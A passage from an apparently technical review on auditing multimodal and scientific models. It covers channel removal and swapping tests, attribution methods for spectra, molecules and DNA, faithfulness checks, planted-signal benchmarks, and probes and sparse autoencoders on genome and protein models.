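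| 50 / 90 / 90 / 90 (complete overlap) | 0 | 40 | 20 and 20 | −40 |
| 50 / 50 / 50 / 90 (both needed) | 40 | 0 | 20 and 20 | +40 |

When two channels overlap completely, removing either one does not lower accuracy, so an auditor who removed them one at a time would conclude that the model used neither. When the model needs both, testing each channel alone would lead to the same mistake. An auditor should therefore report the accuracy for every combination of channels, or at least the interaction alongside the Shapley values.

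Tian and colleagues' figures suggest that the information in visible-light and thermal pictures overlaps a lot in practice. Subtracting CPFM's miss rates from 100 gives detection scores of 53.3 with visible light, 82.2 with thermal and 93.4 with both. If the detector finds nobody when both pictures are blank, and so scores 0, the Shapley values are about 61 points for thermal and 32 for visible light, with an interaction of −42. These are rough estimates, because the published miss rate is an average on a logarithmic scale.

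The number of combinations doubles with each added channel. Three channels require eight tests, but treating each of Sentinel-2's 13 bands as a channel would require 8,192. With more channels than that, auditors usually estimate the values from a random sample of channel orders.

### The case against explaining each channel separately

Many explanation tools highlight the important parts of one channel at a time. Agarwal argues that researchers should stop relying on these tools for multimodal models. In his main example, a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. One tool highlights cloudy areas of the lungs and another highlights the word "cough". The model may have relied on the notes alone, even though both results look sensible to a clinician.

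Agarwal proposes three requirements for a better explanation. First, when removing a channel changes the output, the explanation for that channel must change too. Second, keeping only the parts the explanation highlights must leave the output about the same, and removing only those parts must change it substantially. Third, small changes to one channel that don't affect its meaning must not greatly alter the explanation of any channel.

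The formula for the first requirement is weaker than its description. It sets only a minimum for ΔEₘ, the change in the explanation: ΔEₘ ≥ αₘΔfₘ − βₘ, where Δfₘ is the change in the model's output and the constants satisfy αₘ > 0 and βₘ ≥ 0. If the model ignores the X-ray, Δfₘ is zero and any explanation meets the condition, including a heatmap that wrongly highlights the lungs. The formula therefore also needs an upper limit on ΔEₘ. It has the same problem as removal tests, too, since Δfₘ can be close to zero when the X-ray and the notes each contain enough for the diagnosis.

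This position paper relies on examples and does not measure how often separate explanations mislead people. Its most practical lesson is that an auditor should run the removal test before looking at any heatmap. If neither removing nor replacing the X-ray changes the diagnosis, a heatmap that convincingly highlights the lungs is no evidence that the model used them.

### Swapping a channel with another sample's

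Removing a channel shows how much worse the model performs without it, while replacing it with the same channel from another sample shows whether wrong content can mislead the model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared both methods in *When Audio and Video Mislead*. They asked three open models to name the emotion in lines of dialogue from a sitcom and from acted conversations. The models always received the transcript and up to ten earlier lines. The researchers supplied the matching audio and video, left out one or both, or took them from another conversation.

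On the sitcom lines, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 61.88% from text alone and 62.84% with the correct audio and video, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Yet swapping the audio changed 15.12% of its answers. Many of these changes don't show up in accuracy, because some wrong answers become right and others change to a different wrong answer. An auditor should count changed answers as well as errors.

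Comparing the two tests separates the loss of useful information from the harm done by misleading information. Removing the audio lowered Qwen's accuracy from 62.84% to 61.00%, while swapping in the wrong audio lowered it to 59.00%. About half of the drop from swapping therefore came from losing the right audio, and half from receiving the wrong audio.

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with three different random pairings. Swapping both audio and video lowered accuracy in all 18 comparisons with the full input. But the wrong audio and video were not always worse than none, since MiniCPM-o 2.6 did 1.56 points better with them than with text alone on the acted conversations. This result depends on how the researchers counted failed outputs.

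Baichuan-Omni-1.5's results show why it helps to test every combination. The model scored 36.63% on the sitcom lines from text alone and exactly the same with audio and video added, so removing both together would suggest that neither had any effect. But it scored 40.73% with only audio added and 36.90% with only video added. With the text always present, these figures give Shapley values of about +1.9 points for audio and −1.9 for video. Audio improved the score only when the model didn't also receive the video.

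In *Mol-LLM*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) used swapping on a channel that people cannot sense. They gave a language model each molecule as both a string of symbols and a graph of its atoms and bonds. When the model predicted molecular properties, they replaced either the string or the graph with one from a random molecule. After ordinary training, the model relied largely on the string and barely used the graph.

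A model can ignore the graph without losing accuracy, because the string describes much the same structure. But an explanation that highlights atoms in the graph would then be misleading. Lee and colleagues tried to make the model use the graph more by corrupting some of the string's symbols during training. They also trained the model to give the correct answer a lower probability when the graph lacked features needed for the task, such as a particular group of atoms.

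### Setting channels in conflict

A swap often creates a conflict between channels by accident, but researchers can also design inputs in which each channel supports a different answer. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this with logic puzzles in *Compose and Fuse*. They presented the facts as text, synthetic speech or a simple diagram, and always gave the rules for combining them as text. They tested four open models on 1,000 puzzles per condition.

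When the channels disagreed, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 followed the diagram 49.0% of the time, and Qwen2.5-Omni followed the speech 44.6% of the time. MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Phi-4 Multimodal most often followed the text (49.0% and 46.1%). Models did not always favour the channel they handled best. On another set of puzzles, which included irrelevant facts, Baichuan scored 94.8% when all the facts were in text and 60.2% when they were all in diagrams.

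A conflict test shows which channel a model follows when its channels disagree, but the result may not apply when they agree. Reliance also depends on how the task divides the information. When each channel held a different fact that was enough on its own to solve the puzzle, the models averaged 98.7%. When each channel held one of three facts that the models had to combine, they averaged 52.0%, compared with 73.2% when all three facts were in diagrams.

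The models could recognise the individual facts almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues examined three models further and substantially improved their performance by asking them to list the facts before reasoning from them. A channel may therefore seem to add little even when the model reads it correctly, because the model fails to combine it with the others. These puzzles are artificial, and no one knows whether the same pattern holds for thermal or molecular data.

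Conflicts also occur in real recordings. In *When One Modality Sabotages the Others*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined these conflicts one decision at a time. They queried a language model four times for each video clip, once each with the transcript, a description of the voice, a description of the face and scene, and all three together. Each query produced a list of possible emotions with confidence scores from 1 to 100. Software added up the scores for each emotion and chose the emotion with the highest total.

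Adding the channels' scores lets a single overconfident channel override the others. If the transcript gives joy 40 points, the picture gives it 30 and the joint view gives it 20, joy totals 90, so the combined answer is anger if the voice alone gives anger 95. The researchers call a channel's wrong answer potential sabotage if its confidence is at least 70%, and successful sabotage if the combined answer is the same wrong one. Across three emotion datasets, audio was the main source of sabotage and text contributed most to correct answers.

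Zhang, Kim and colleagues warn that even successful sabotage doesn't prove that one channel caused the error, because several may have supported the same wrong answer. The method also replaces the model's usual way of combining channels with a sum of scores. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised accuracy from 30% to 45% on one dataset but lowered it from 35% to 23% on another, so the audited system can behave quite differently from the original. And because the language model received the voice as a written description, some of the errors attributed to audio may have come from the model that wrote it. To use this method on thermal images or DNA, an auditor would first need a reliable way to describe them in words.

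The researchers also asked the language model to rate the quality of each input and gave low-rated inputs less weight. This did not improve top-answer accuracy overall, and it lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 8 points on one dataset, which suggests that a model's ratings of its inputs are a poor substitute for testing them.

### Information that is present but unused

A channel can contain the information a task needs, and that information can reach the model's last layer, without improving the model's answers. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) found this in tests of two speech models and three image models. Ultravox, one of the speech models, identified which of six emotions a speaker was expressing 17.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. But a probe (a small classifier) trained on activations from Ultravox's last layer identified the emotion 55.7% of the time.

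Billa explains the gap with an idea from communication theory. A mismatched decoder is a receiver designed for one kind of signal that gets another. A language model trained mostly on text has learned to use the patterns that occur in text, and it may be unable to use other patterns that an encoder passes to it. For an attribute S, such as emotion, Billa defines the gap as

Δ(S) = I(Z; S) − GMI(S)

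The first term is the information about S in Z, the vectors the language model receives. The second, the generalised mutual information, is how much of that information the model can extract with its fixed way of scoring answers.

Billa tested this account by training a small set of additional weights in Ultravox's language model to identify emotions, leaving the speech encoder unchanged. The model's accuracy rose from 17.3% to 61.8%, while the probe's rose only from 55.7% to 63.2%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from using information that was already present.

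Billa also claims that patterns foreign to text actively interfere with the model, but the evidence for this is weaker. In one image model, removing 53 such patterns reduced the prediction error by 11.1%, but removing 53 random patterns also reduced it by 5.1%, so part of the benefit did not depend on which patterns were removed. The theory also produces a score that should be higher for models that lose more information, but of two closely matched image models, the one that lost less had the higher score.

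Billa did not test infrared, molecules or DNA, but the argument should apply to them whenever a language model trained mainly on text receives them in encoded form. The argument also fits Shrivastava and colleagues' finding that brief training on thermal data greatly reduced one model's temperature errors. If an auditor removes a channel and finds no effect, that result applies only to the current version of the model. Further training could make the model start using the channel even if the input and its encoder stay the same, so the auditor should repeat the test after each update.

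### Inputs the model never met in training

The main objection to removing or swapping channels is that the model then receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. A detector that has always received a normal thermal image may fail on a blank one partly because the input is unfamiliar and partly because the thermal information is missing.

Tian and colleagues' results suggest that this effect can be large. They trained the same detector design in two ways. With ordinary training, blanking the thermal picture raised the miss rate by 57 points, from 13.46% to 70.72%. With training that included some pairs with one degraded picture, it raised the miss rate by only 23 points, from 8.63% to 31.35%. The strangeness of blank pictures may not explain all of the difference, since the second version may also have learned to get more from the visible picture. Thushara and colleagues similarly hid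 blocks of the visible picture while training their thermal model, to stop it relying too much on visible light.

An auditor who cannot change the training can try several replacements for a channel to see how much the result depends on the choice of replacement. With another of Tian and colleagues' detectors, adding noise to the thermal picture raised the miss rate from 15.52% to 25.15%, while adding it to the visible picture raised it to 16.77%. Blanking the pictures instead raised it to 64.55% and 23.63%, respectively. The thermal picture mattered more in both tests, but blanking either picture raised the miss rate at least five times as much as adding noise did. The ranking is therefore much safer to report than either test's figures. "Blank" also has no fixed meaning for many signals. In an array of temperatures, for example, zeros may describe a scene at exactly 0 °C.

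More realistic replacements can reduce the problem. An auditor might swap in a thermal picture taken by the same camera at the same place and hour, but it could still show a pedestrian where the visible picture shows an empty road. Using only thermal pictures that match the visible one avoids such contradictions, but it also preserves the information the two pictures share. The test then measures only what the thermal picture adds beyond the visible one, so a model that relies heavily on thermal outlines may appear to barely use them.

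Developers can instead train a new model without the channel, so that it never learns to expect that input. *Modality-Decoupled RGB-Thermal Object Detector via Query Fusion* (2026) includes single-channel models for comparison, and a test that reduces one picture's contrast to zero. But retraining measures how useful the channel is for the task, which can differ from how much the original model relies on it. If a new visible-only model in the earlier example reached 85%, infrared would add 5 points on the task, although the existing model loses 10 points without it.

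Even a perfect replacement would show only that a channel matters, not which information in it the model uses. A pedestrian detector that fails without its thermal image may have used body heat, the outline of a person or a camera flaw that coincided with pedestrians. Finding out which requires scoring parts of the channel, such as regions or wavelengths. Kim and colleagues' swapped audio differed in both words and tone of voice, so the 15% of Qwen's answers that changed do not show that the model responds to tone.

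## Tracing a decision to wavelengths, atoms or DNA positions

Attribution scores how much each part of an input channel contributed to one output. The parts may be wavelengths in a spectrum, atoms in a molecule or letters in a DNA sequence. Software can easily compute and plot these scores, but someone who can't interpret the input has little chance of noticing when a score is wrong.

### Two ways to compute the scores

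The more direct method changes one position at a time. DNA researchers call it in silico mutagenesis because it imitates mutations on a computer. Suppose a model reads 500 letters of DNA and predicts the probability that a certain protein binds there. The auditor records the prediction for the original sequence, say 0.90, then substitutes each of the three other letters at every position and runs the model again. If the substitutions at position 212 give 0.35, 0.41 and 0.50, the average drop is 0.48, which is that position's score. If the substitutions at position 40 leave the prediction at 0.90, its score is zero. Testing every substitution takes 1,500 runs, and the auditor needs only the model's outputs.

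This method misses redundant positions, just as removing one channel at a time misses overlapping channels. If the sequence contains two copies of a binding site and either is enough to produce the model's prediction, every letter in both copies scores zero. The auditor could change letters two at a time, but a 500-letter sequence allows about 1.1 million such changes.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, avoids this by changing the whole input gradually. It starts from a neutral baseline x′, such as an input of all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. At each point along the way, it measures the gradient, which is how fast the output f changes when part i of the input changes slightly. The score for part i is the average gradient along the line, multiplied by the distance that part i has moved:

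IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice, software averages the gradient at a few dozen points.

For a simple version of the two binding sites, let f(x) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if a site is present and 0 if it is absent. With both sites present the output is 1, and deleting either leaves it at 1. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline with both at 0 and raises them together. The output rises until each reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, so each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, and each site scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. Integrated gradients scores add up to this difference in general.

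The scores depend on the baseline, though, and there is no neutral DNA sequence to use as one. The points along the line are also unlike real data. Models commonly receive each DNA letter as four numbers, a one for the letter present and zeros for the other three. Halfway from a baseline of zeros, every position has 0.5 in place of the one, which never occurs in the training data.

### Deleting and restoring bands in order of importance

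Attribution scores are faithful if they match what the model computes. An auditor can test this by replacing parts of the input in order, from highest score to lowest, and recording the model's confidence after each step. If the ranking is right, confidence should fall early in this deletion test. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the parts in the same order, so confidence should rise early.

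The area under the resulting curve summarises each test. A smaller area is better for deletion and a larger one for insertion. Suppose confidence starts at 0.95 and an auditor deletes a fifth of the bands at a time. If one ranking produces confidences of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15, the area is 0.31. If another produces 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.15, the area is 0.64, so the first ranking is better.

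Haidar and Oramas (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Dimensionality Reduction for Hyperspectral Imaging*, ran both tests on two standard hyperspectral images, one of the University of Pavia in 103 bands and one of farmland at Salinas in 204 bands. Two neural networks, Tri-CNN and HSI-CNN, classified small patches of each image by type of ground cover.

The researchers compared three attribution methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. SHAP estimates Shapley values, here from 30 random subsets of bands. RISE hides a random half of the bands in each of 5,000 trials and gives higher scores to the bands that were visible when the model's confidence was high.

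For each patch, they added up the positive scores of each band across the pixels and ranked the bands by this total. In the deletion test, they replaced the top 20% of bands with their average values in the training data, then the next 20%, and so on until no original values remained. The insertion test started with every band set to zero.

Confidence fell during deletion and rose during insertion for every method. This test is easy to pass, because replacing more and more of an input would lower confidence under almost any ranking, and the paper includes no random ranking for comparison. Confidence also partly recovered when the last fifth of the bands was replaced, which Haidar and Oramas attribute to the average values being close to what the networks had learned. A spectrum made entirely of averages may well resemble the training data more closely than one that is half real and half average.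 If so, part of the earlier fall in confidence came from the unusual mix of real and average values.

Another test multiplied each input by its scores, which weakens the low-scoring bands, and measured how much confidence the network lost. No method was best in every case. With relevance propagation, Tri-CNN's confidence fell by only 2.0% on Pavia, the smallest drop of the three methods, but by 26.6% on Salinas, the largest. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that works well on one dataset will work well on the next.

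Haidar and Oramas then picked the 30 bands that each method ranked most influential and retrained the networks on those alone. Tri-CNN's accuracy hardly changed, falling from 91.94% to between 91.21% and 91.68% on Pavia and staying within 0.03 points of 99.85% on Salinas. HSI-CNN lost about 2.3 points on Pavia and between 1.4 and 2.6 on Salinas, so the abstract's claim that 30 bands match or exceed the full spectrum holds for only one of the two networks. The paper doesn't compare these selections with 30 random or evenly spaced bands, which might have done nearly as well because neighbouring bands carry much the same information.

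The paper also argues that the methods' results agree with each other and with known science. On Pavia, all three methods selected bands between 0.43 and 0.84 micrometres, a range that includes the light chlorophyll absorbs. But the sensor only covers 0.43 to 0.86 micrometres, so almost any selection would fall in that range. For Tri-CNN, relevance propagation selected most heavily around 0.55 micrometres, in the green, while SHAP peaked at 0.73, at the far edge of red, and experts could find a reason for either.

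### Five methods on the same DNA sequences

Genomics allows a stricter test, because databases record where many proteins bind to DNA. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, audited five attribution methods on three genome models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3). The models predicted whether each of five transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and help control genes, would bind to a given sequence. The researchers trained the models on about 289,000 sequences and kept chromosome 9 for testing. They then compared the explanations with known binding sites in more than 88,000 sequences, taken from the UniBind database.

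The methods included in silico mutagenesis and integrated gradients. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back to the letters. LIME masks random parts of the input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The categorical Jacobian measures how changing one position alters the letters the model predicts elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues averaged those effects to get one score per position. This method doesn't directly measure the effect on the binding prediction, so some disagreement with the others is expected.

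The methods agreed poorly. For each pair of methods, the researchers compared how the two ranked all positions, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The highest average was 0.373, between in silico mutagenesis and LIME, and the lowest was −0.021, between integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian. Low values are less concerning if most letters in a sequence don't matter, because the order of unimportant letters is then mostly noise.

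Comparing the 20 highest-scoring positions avoids that problem. For each pair of methods, Zhou and colleagues divided the number of positions on both lists by the number on at least one. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients overlapped most, at 0.494. This means they agreed on about 13 positions out of 20, because two lists that share 13 have 27 different positions between them, which gives 0.48. All the other pairs agreed on fewer. The paper understates the overlap when it describes 0.494 as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions.

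The deletion test replaced supposedly important letters with N, the symbol for an unknown letter. On sequences that bind the protein CTCF, NTv3's prediction fell fastest with in silico mutagenesis and slowest with DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian. Across the five proteins, integrated gradients usually did best, though its results varied a lot between sequences. For SP1 and TBP, the area under the deletion curve was close to 1 for all five methods, so NTv3's confidence stayed high as the letters were replaced.

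Finally, Zhou and colleagues checked whether the explanations highlighted the known binding sites. For each site, they took the stretch of the same length with the highest total score and measured how much of the site it covered. The table gives the results for NTv3, the most accurate of the three models.

| Protein | Why Zhou and colleagues chose it | Model accuracy | Typical overlap with the known site |
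|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear site | 95.0% | Above 0.5 for all methods |
| MAX | Long, clear site | 88.5% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short site of about six letters | 94.1% | 0.2 to 0.4, but near zero for the categorical Jacobian |
| SP1 | Binds in regions rich in G and C | 87.2% | Close to zero |
| TBP | Binds in regions rich in A and T | 85.3% | Close to zero |

MAX was supposed to be an easy case in which any valid method must succeed, so its result is almost as worrying as those for SP1 and TBP. The accuracies also show that a model can predict well even when its explanations miss the site nearly every time. But DNABERT-2 was right only 58.7% of the time on MAX, so its explanations there could hardly be informative.

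Even for SP1, a researcher could find a few sequences in which the highest scores fall on the binding site, and publish only those. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025 to see how common such selective evidence is. Of these papers, 86% used a single interpretability method, and nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the results. Only 2.81% included laboratory experiments to confirm them. Most papers showed one to three successful examples, usually without reporting how many others the researchers had looked at.

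A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted these facts from the papers. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with its output 98% of the time on average, but only 96% of the time on the type of validation. An error rate of 4% is small compared with "nearly half" but larger than the laboratory figure of 2.81%, which is therefore only a rough estimate. The search also covered proteins and gene expression, so the findings are not only about the habits of people who work with DNA models.

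### A wrong explanation or an unexpected model

An explanation that misses the known binding site may misdescribe the model, or it may correctly show that the model uses something other than the site. An auditor has to know which, because the first case calls for a better attribution method and the second for a better model.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that background composition, the proportions of the four DNA letters, confounded the explanations for SP1 and TBP. But their results are also consistent with the model itself relying on composition. They matched the negative examples to the positive ones by chromosome and length, and mention no matching by composition. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, so a model could do fairly well just by estimating how common those letters are. An accurate explanation of such a model would spread its scores over the whole region and fail the overlap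 test.

The deletion test should help here. If the highlighted letters lie outside the site and deleting them destroys the prediction, the model was using something outside the site. For SP1 and TBP, deletion barely affected the prediction. The rankings may have been wrong, the remaining letters may have been enough to show the composition, or the model may give high scores to sequences full of N. Running a sequence made entirely of N through the model would test the last possibility.

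An auditor could also scramble only the letters of the known site. If the prediction stays high and the sequence has no second copy of the site, the prediction didn't depend on the site, and explanations that omit it may be correct. Scrambling the entire sequence keeps its composition but destroys nearly everything else. If the model still predicts binding, it is probably using composition.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both of the usual ways of grading explanations. Comparing them with a fixed correct answer, such as a known binding site, ignores which model is being explained. Deletion-style tests do take account of the model, but they assume that a part of the input matters if changing it artificially changes the output, and many of the methods they grade assume the same. This shared assumption probably gave in silico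 mutagenesis an advantage in the deletion test for CTCF, since its scores already measure the effect of changing letters.

Their experiments used models that based decisions about credit or crime on a protected attribute, such as sex or race, but behaved differently on artificial inputs. This made SHAP or LIME rank a harmless attribute as the most important one. Two scores based on altering the input should have been better for explanations that identified the protected attribute, but they were in only 10 of 20 tests.

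Rawal and colleagues' own score passed all 10 of its tests. It takes the attributes an explanation ranks highest, finds real cases with similar values, and checks whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case in question, so it needs no artificial inputs. The method might work less well on spectra, because a band the model ignores can predict the output almost as well as the neighbouring band the model uses. Rawal and colleagues tested it only on tables whose columns have names people understand.

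### Planting a signal with a known answer

Researchers can remove much of the doubt by deciding in advance what the right explanation is. The simplest way is to label the training data by a rule they invented. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) describes models trained on molecules labelled by such rules, such as whether the molecule contained a certain ring of atoms. The researchers then checked whether attribution gave the highest scores to the atoms that the rule depended on.

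A trained model may still learn a different rule that gives nearly the same answers. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) reports many models that predicted planted labels very well but had poor attribution scores. The researchers used the atoms that attribution had wrongly highlighted to design molecules that exposed weaknesses in the models. This is good evidence that, in those cases, the explanations were right and the models had learned the wrong rule.

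In *SpecReX*, Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2025) planted peaks in simulated Raman spectra. Raman spectroscopy identifies chemicals by how they change the wavelength of laser light. In the simplest dataset, a peak at one of two fixed positions determined the class, and a second peak, at a random position, was irrelevant. Their attribution method replaces stretches of the spectrum and checks whether the classification stays the same. Each replacement is a slightly noisy line between the two ends of the stretch, because a run of zeros would look like a detector fault.

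On the simplest dataset, SpecReX highlighted about 2 peaks per spectrum, while three versions of SHAP highlighted between 276 and 285. On the most complex one, SpecReX highlighted about 1 peak for one class and 11 for the other, while the SHAP versions highlighted roughly 580 to 600. A shorter list is easier for a chemist to check, but these figures measure only how many peaks a method returned, not whether they were the right ones, so a method that always returned one wrong peak would score well. Plots of selected spectra show SpecReX finding the planted peaks. But the classifiers were only about 83% accurate on these two datasets, so they may not have learned the planted rule completely.

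A stricter test is to build the rule into the model. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 neural networks by hand so that each detects one particular arrangement of atoms. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules. Because they were not trained, they cannot have learned a shortcut. If an explanation wrongly ranks other atoms above those in the pattern, the attribution method is at fault.

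The researchers tested seven methods and counted a pattern as solved only if every atom in it scored higher than every atom outside it, in every tested molecule that contained the pattern. They also built each network with two different final steps, which give the same yes-or-no answers. One takes the strongest match anywhere in the molecule, and the other combines the matches with a smoother formula.

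Integrated gradients solved 11 of the 14 patterns with the smoother final step, but only 1 with the other final step. No other method solved more than 2 with either. Two popular methods designed for molecular networks, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, mostly did no better than random scores. The standard is strict, since an error on one molecule is enough to fail a pattern. With the smoother final step, integrated gradients failed one pattern because of errors on just two molecules, but on another it was wrong about 15% of the time.

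Matuszek and colleagues traced one of the two rare failures to the path that integrated gradients follows. A carbon atom outside the pattern had no effect on the network's answer for the complete molecule. But partway along the path, when all the atoms were only partly present, it strengthened the signal inside the network and so received a positive score. An auditor who saw that score would wrongly conclude that the network used the carbon atom in its decision.

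In one experiment, two versions of the same network gave identical answers for real molecules. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in the first version, but in the second it spread scores to atoms outside the pattern, because the network performed redundant calculations on them. Integrated gradients gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. The scores could differ here because the two versions need to agree only on real molecules, while the method also uses their outputs for molecules that are partly present.

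These hand-built networks show that such failures can happen but, as Matuszek and colleagues stress, not how often they happen in trained models. They also left out patterns that contain rings, which are common in drugs. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) uses trained networks and labels derived from known chemical rules. Explanations failed there even on fairly simple tasks, though the fault could again lie in what the trained networks had learned.

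An auditor could test an attribution method by planting a distinctive signal in some of the training data, retraining a copy of the model and checking whether the method finds the signal. If the copy clearly responds to the signal but the method misses it, the auditor has little reason to trust the method's scores for the original model. Success is weaker evidence, because a strong planted signal is easier to find than the subtle ones a real model may use.

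### What a familiar image offers that a spectrum does not

With photographs, people can roughly check an explanation without a planted signal. If a model labels a picture "cow" and the heatmap highlights the grass, almost anyone will suspect that the model has learned to associate cows with fields. The check is weak because it measures plausibility (whether an explanation looks sensible) rather than faithfulness, but it catches some obvious failures and takes no extra work.

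Most people get no such warning from a string of DNA letters or a graph with 200 bands. They have to look up the highlighted positions in a database or ask a specialist, and a position missing from the database might be an error, a shortcut or a new discovery. Specialists can also find a reason for many different results, as the Pavia bands showed. *Spectral Model eXplainer* (2026) describes a more disciplined procedure for X-ray and gamma-ray spectra. The researchers listed the regions that known physics makes plausible and scored the explanations' agreement with that list separately from their faithfulness. Writing the list before seeing the explanations prevents people from inventing reasons afterwards, but it doesn't show what the model uses.

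Comparing several models doesn't replace the missing check either. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained six types of image network, ten times each, to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures, then compared the heatmaps. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from a late layer, produced very similar maps across the ten versions of each type, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. This is partly because the researchers retrained only the last few layers of each network.

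Grad-CAM maps from different types of network agreed much less, even when the networks predicted people's ratings about equally well. When the researchers instead masked small squares of the picture and recorded the change in the prediction, the maps from different types had almost nothing in common on average. The one exception was VGG16 and VGG19, two closely related networks whose maps had a correlation of 0.35.

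Some of these differences were probably real, because the networks had reached similar accuracy by using different information. Once the researchers allowed for people's ratings of image quality, the two VGG networks' predictions were almost unrelated to authenticity, but the other four networks' predictions were still related to it. In the molecular experiment, the networks followed the same rule and gave the same answers, but the explanations still differed. A disagreement between two heatmaps therefore doesn't show whether the networks used different information or followed the same rule.

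Re Depaolini and Hasson used ordinary pictures, and their networks were only moderately accurate, so the amount of disagreement may differ for spectra or DNA. Disagreement should still occur there, since a model can use 200 correlated bands in many ways to reach the same answer. This matters most when an auditor cannot access the model in use and instead studies an open one with similar accuracy. The explanations may be stable, faithful to the open model and consistent with known chemistry, while the model in use relies on different wavelengths.

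## Reading what the model represents internally

Attribution only points to parts of the input, so for DNA it produces a list of important letters that is about as hard to interpret as the DNA itself. An auditor with access to a model's weights can instead look at its activations, the numbers that each layer computes at every position and passes to the next. If a pattern in the activations reliably appears wherever a protein binds zinc, the auditor can label it a zinc-binding pattern without being able to read the sequence. This approach suits biology because biological databases hold decades of findings to compare such patterns with.

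### Testing for one concept with a probe

Researchers train a probe on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. The simplest kind is linear. If aᵢ is the list of activations at position i, the probe computes

zᵢ = w · aᵢ + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that zᵢ is high where the concept is present and low elsewhere. Since a linear probe can only add up weighted activations, its success suggests that the activations already represented the concept in a simple form.

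Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, trained probes on Evo 2, a model that reads DNA one letter at a time. The probes flag bacterial genes that cause antibiotic resistance, as a quick first check on DNA from mixed samples. They use a layer that produces 4,096 activations per letter. A linear probe that averaged these activations over each stretch of DNA reached an AUC of 0.888, which is the probability that it scored a random resistance gene above a random comparison gene. A probe that also learned which letters to weight more heavily in the average reached 0.977.

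A probe can easily learn a feature that correlates with the concept instead of the concept itself. Resistance genes might differ from other DNA in length, proportion of G and C, or species of origin. The researchers therefore paired nearly every resistance gene with another gene from the same genome, similar in length and composition. Matching controls only for the properties they chose to match, so they also trained probes to tell resistance to one class of drug from resistance to others, and checked that these probes gave low scores to unrelated genes.

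The AUC fell to 0.599 on DNA that an earlier model had generated. The labels in that test recorded what was requested in the prompt, and nobody had established what the generated sequences do. The low score may therefore be due to wrong labels as much as to a weak probe.

Probes also can't establish that the model uses the information they detect, as Billa's test of emotion recognition showed. Each probe needs labelled examples of its concept, so an auditor finds only the concepts they thought to look for.

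### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. Researchers use it because a single activation often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The usual explanation, known as superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has activations. Each concept corresponds to a direction, a particular combination of many activations, and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

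The autoencoder tries to recover these directions in two steps. In the notation of Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, slightly simplified, the encoder turns the activations x at one position into a longer list of features z, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from the features:

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices E and D and the constants b and c are learned, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

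L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activations. The second is the sparsity constraint. It adds up the strengths of all the features, weighted by λ, which pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose a model has only two activations, and at one position they are (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the constants are zero. It can rebuild the activations exactly with 0.6 of the first feature and 0.8 of the second, or with 1.0 of the third alone. The penalty is 1.4λ for using the first two features and λ for using the third, so training favours the third. If (0.6, 0.8) occurs mainly at zinc-binding sites, the third feature becomes a marker for them.

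Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and simply keep the k strongest features at each position, setting the rest to zero.

Researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder has, so that number doesn't measure how many concepts the model contains. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation that develops protein models, gives an example in *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*. A small autoencoder might have a single feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one might have separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops.

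### Matching features to known protein concepts

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a protein language model that learns to fill in missing amino acids, the units of a protein. They used a small version with 8 million parameters. Each of its six layers has 320 activations per amino acid, which the autoencoders expanded to 10,240 features.

To label the features, they used Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts mark binding sites, domains and other parts of proteins. A domain is a section that folds or works as a unit. For each pair of a feature and a concept, they calculated

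precision = active positions inside marked regions ÷ all active positions

recall = marked domains with at least one active position ÷ all marked domains

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

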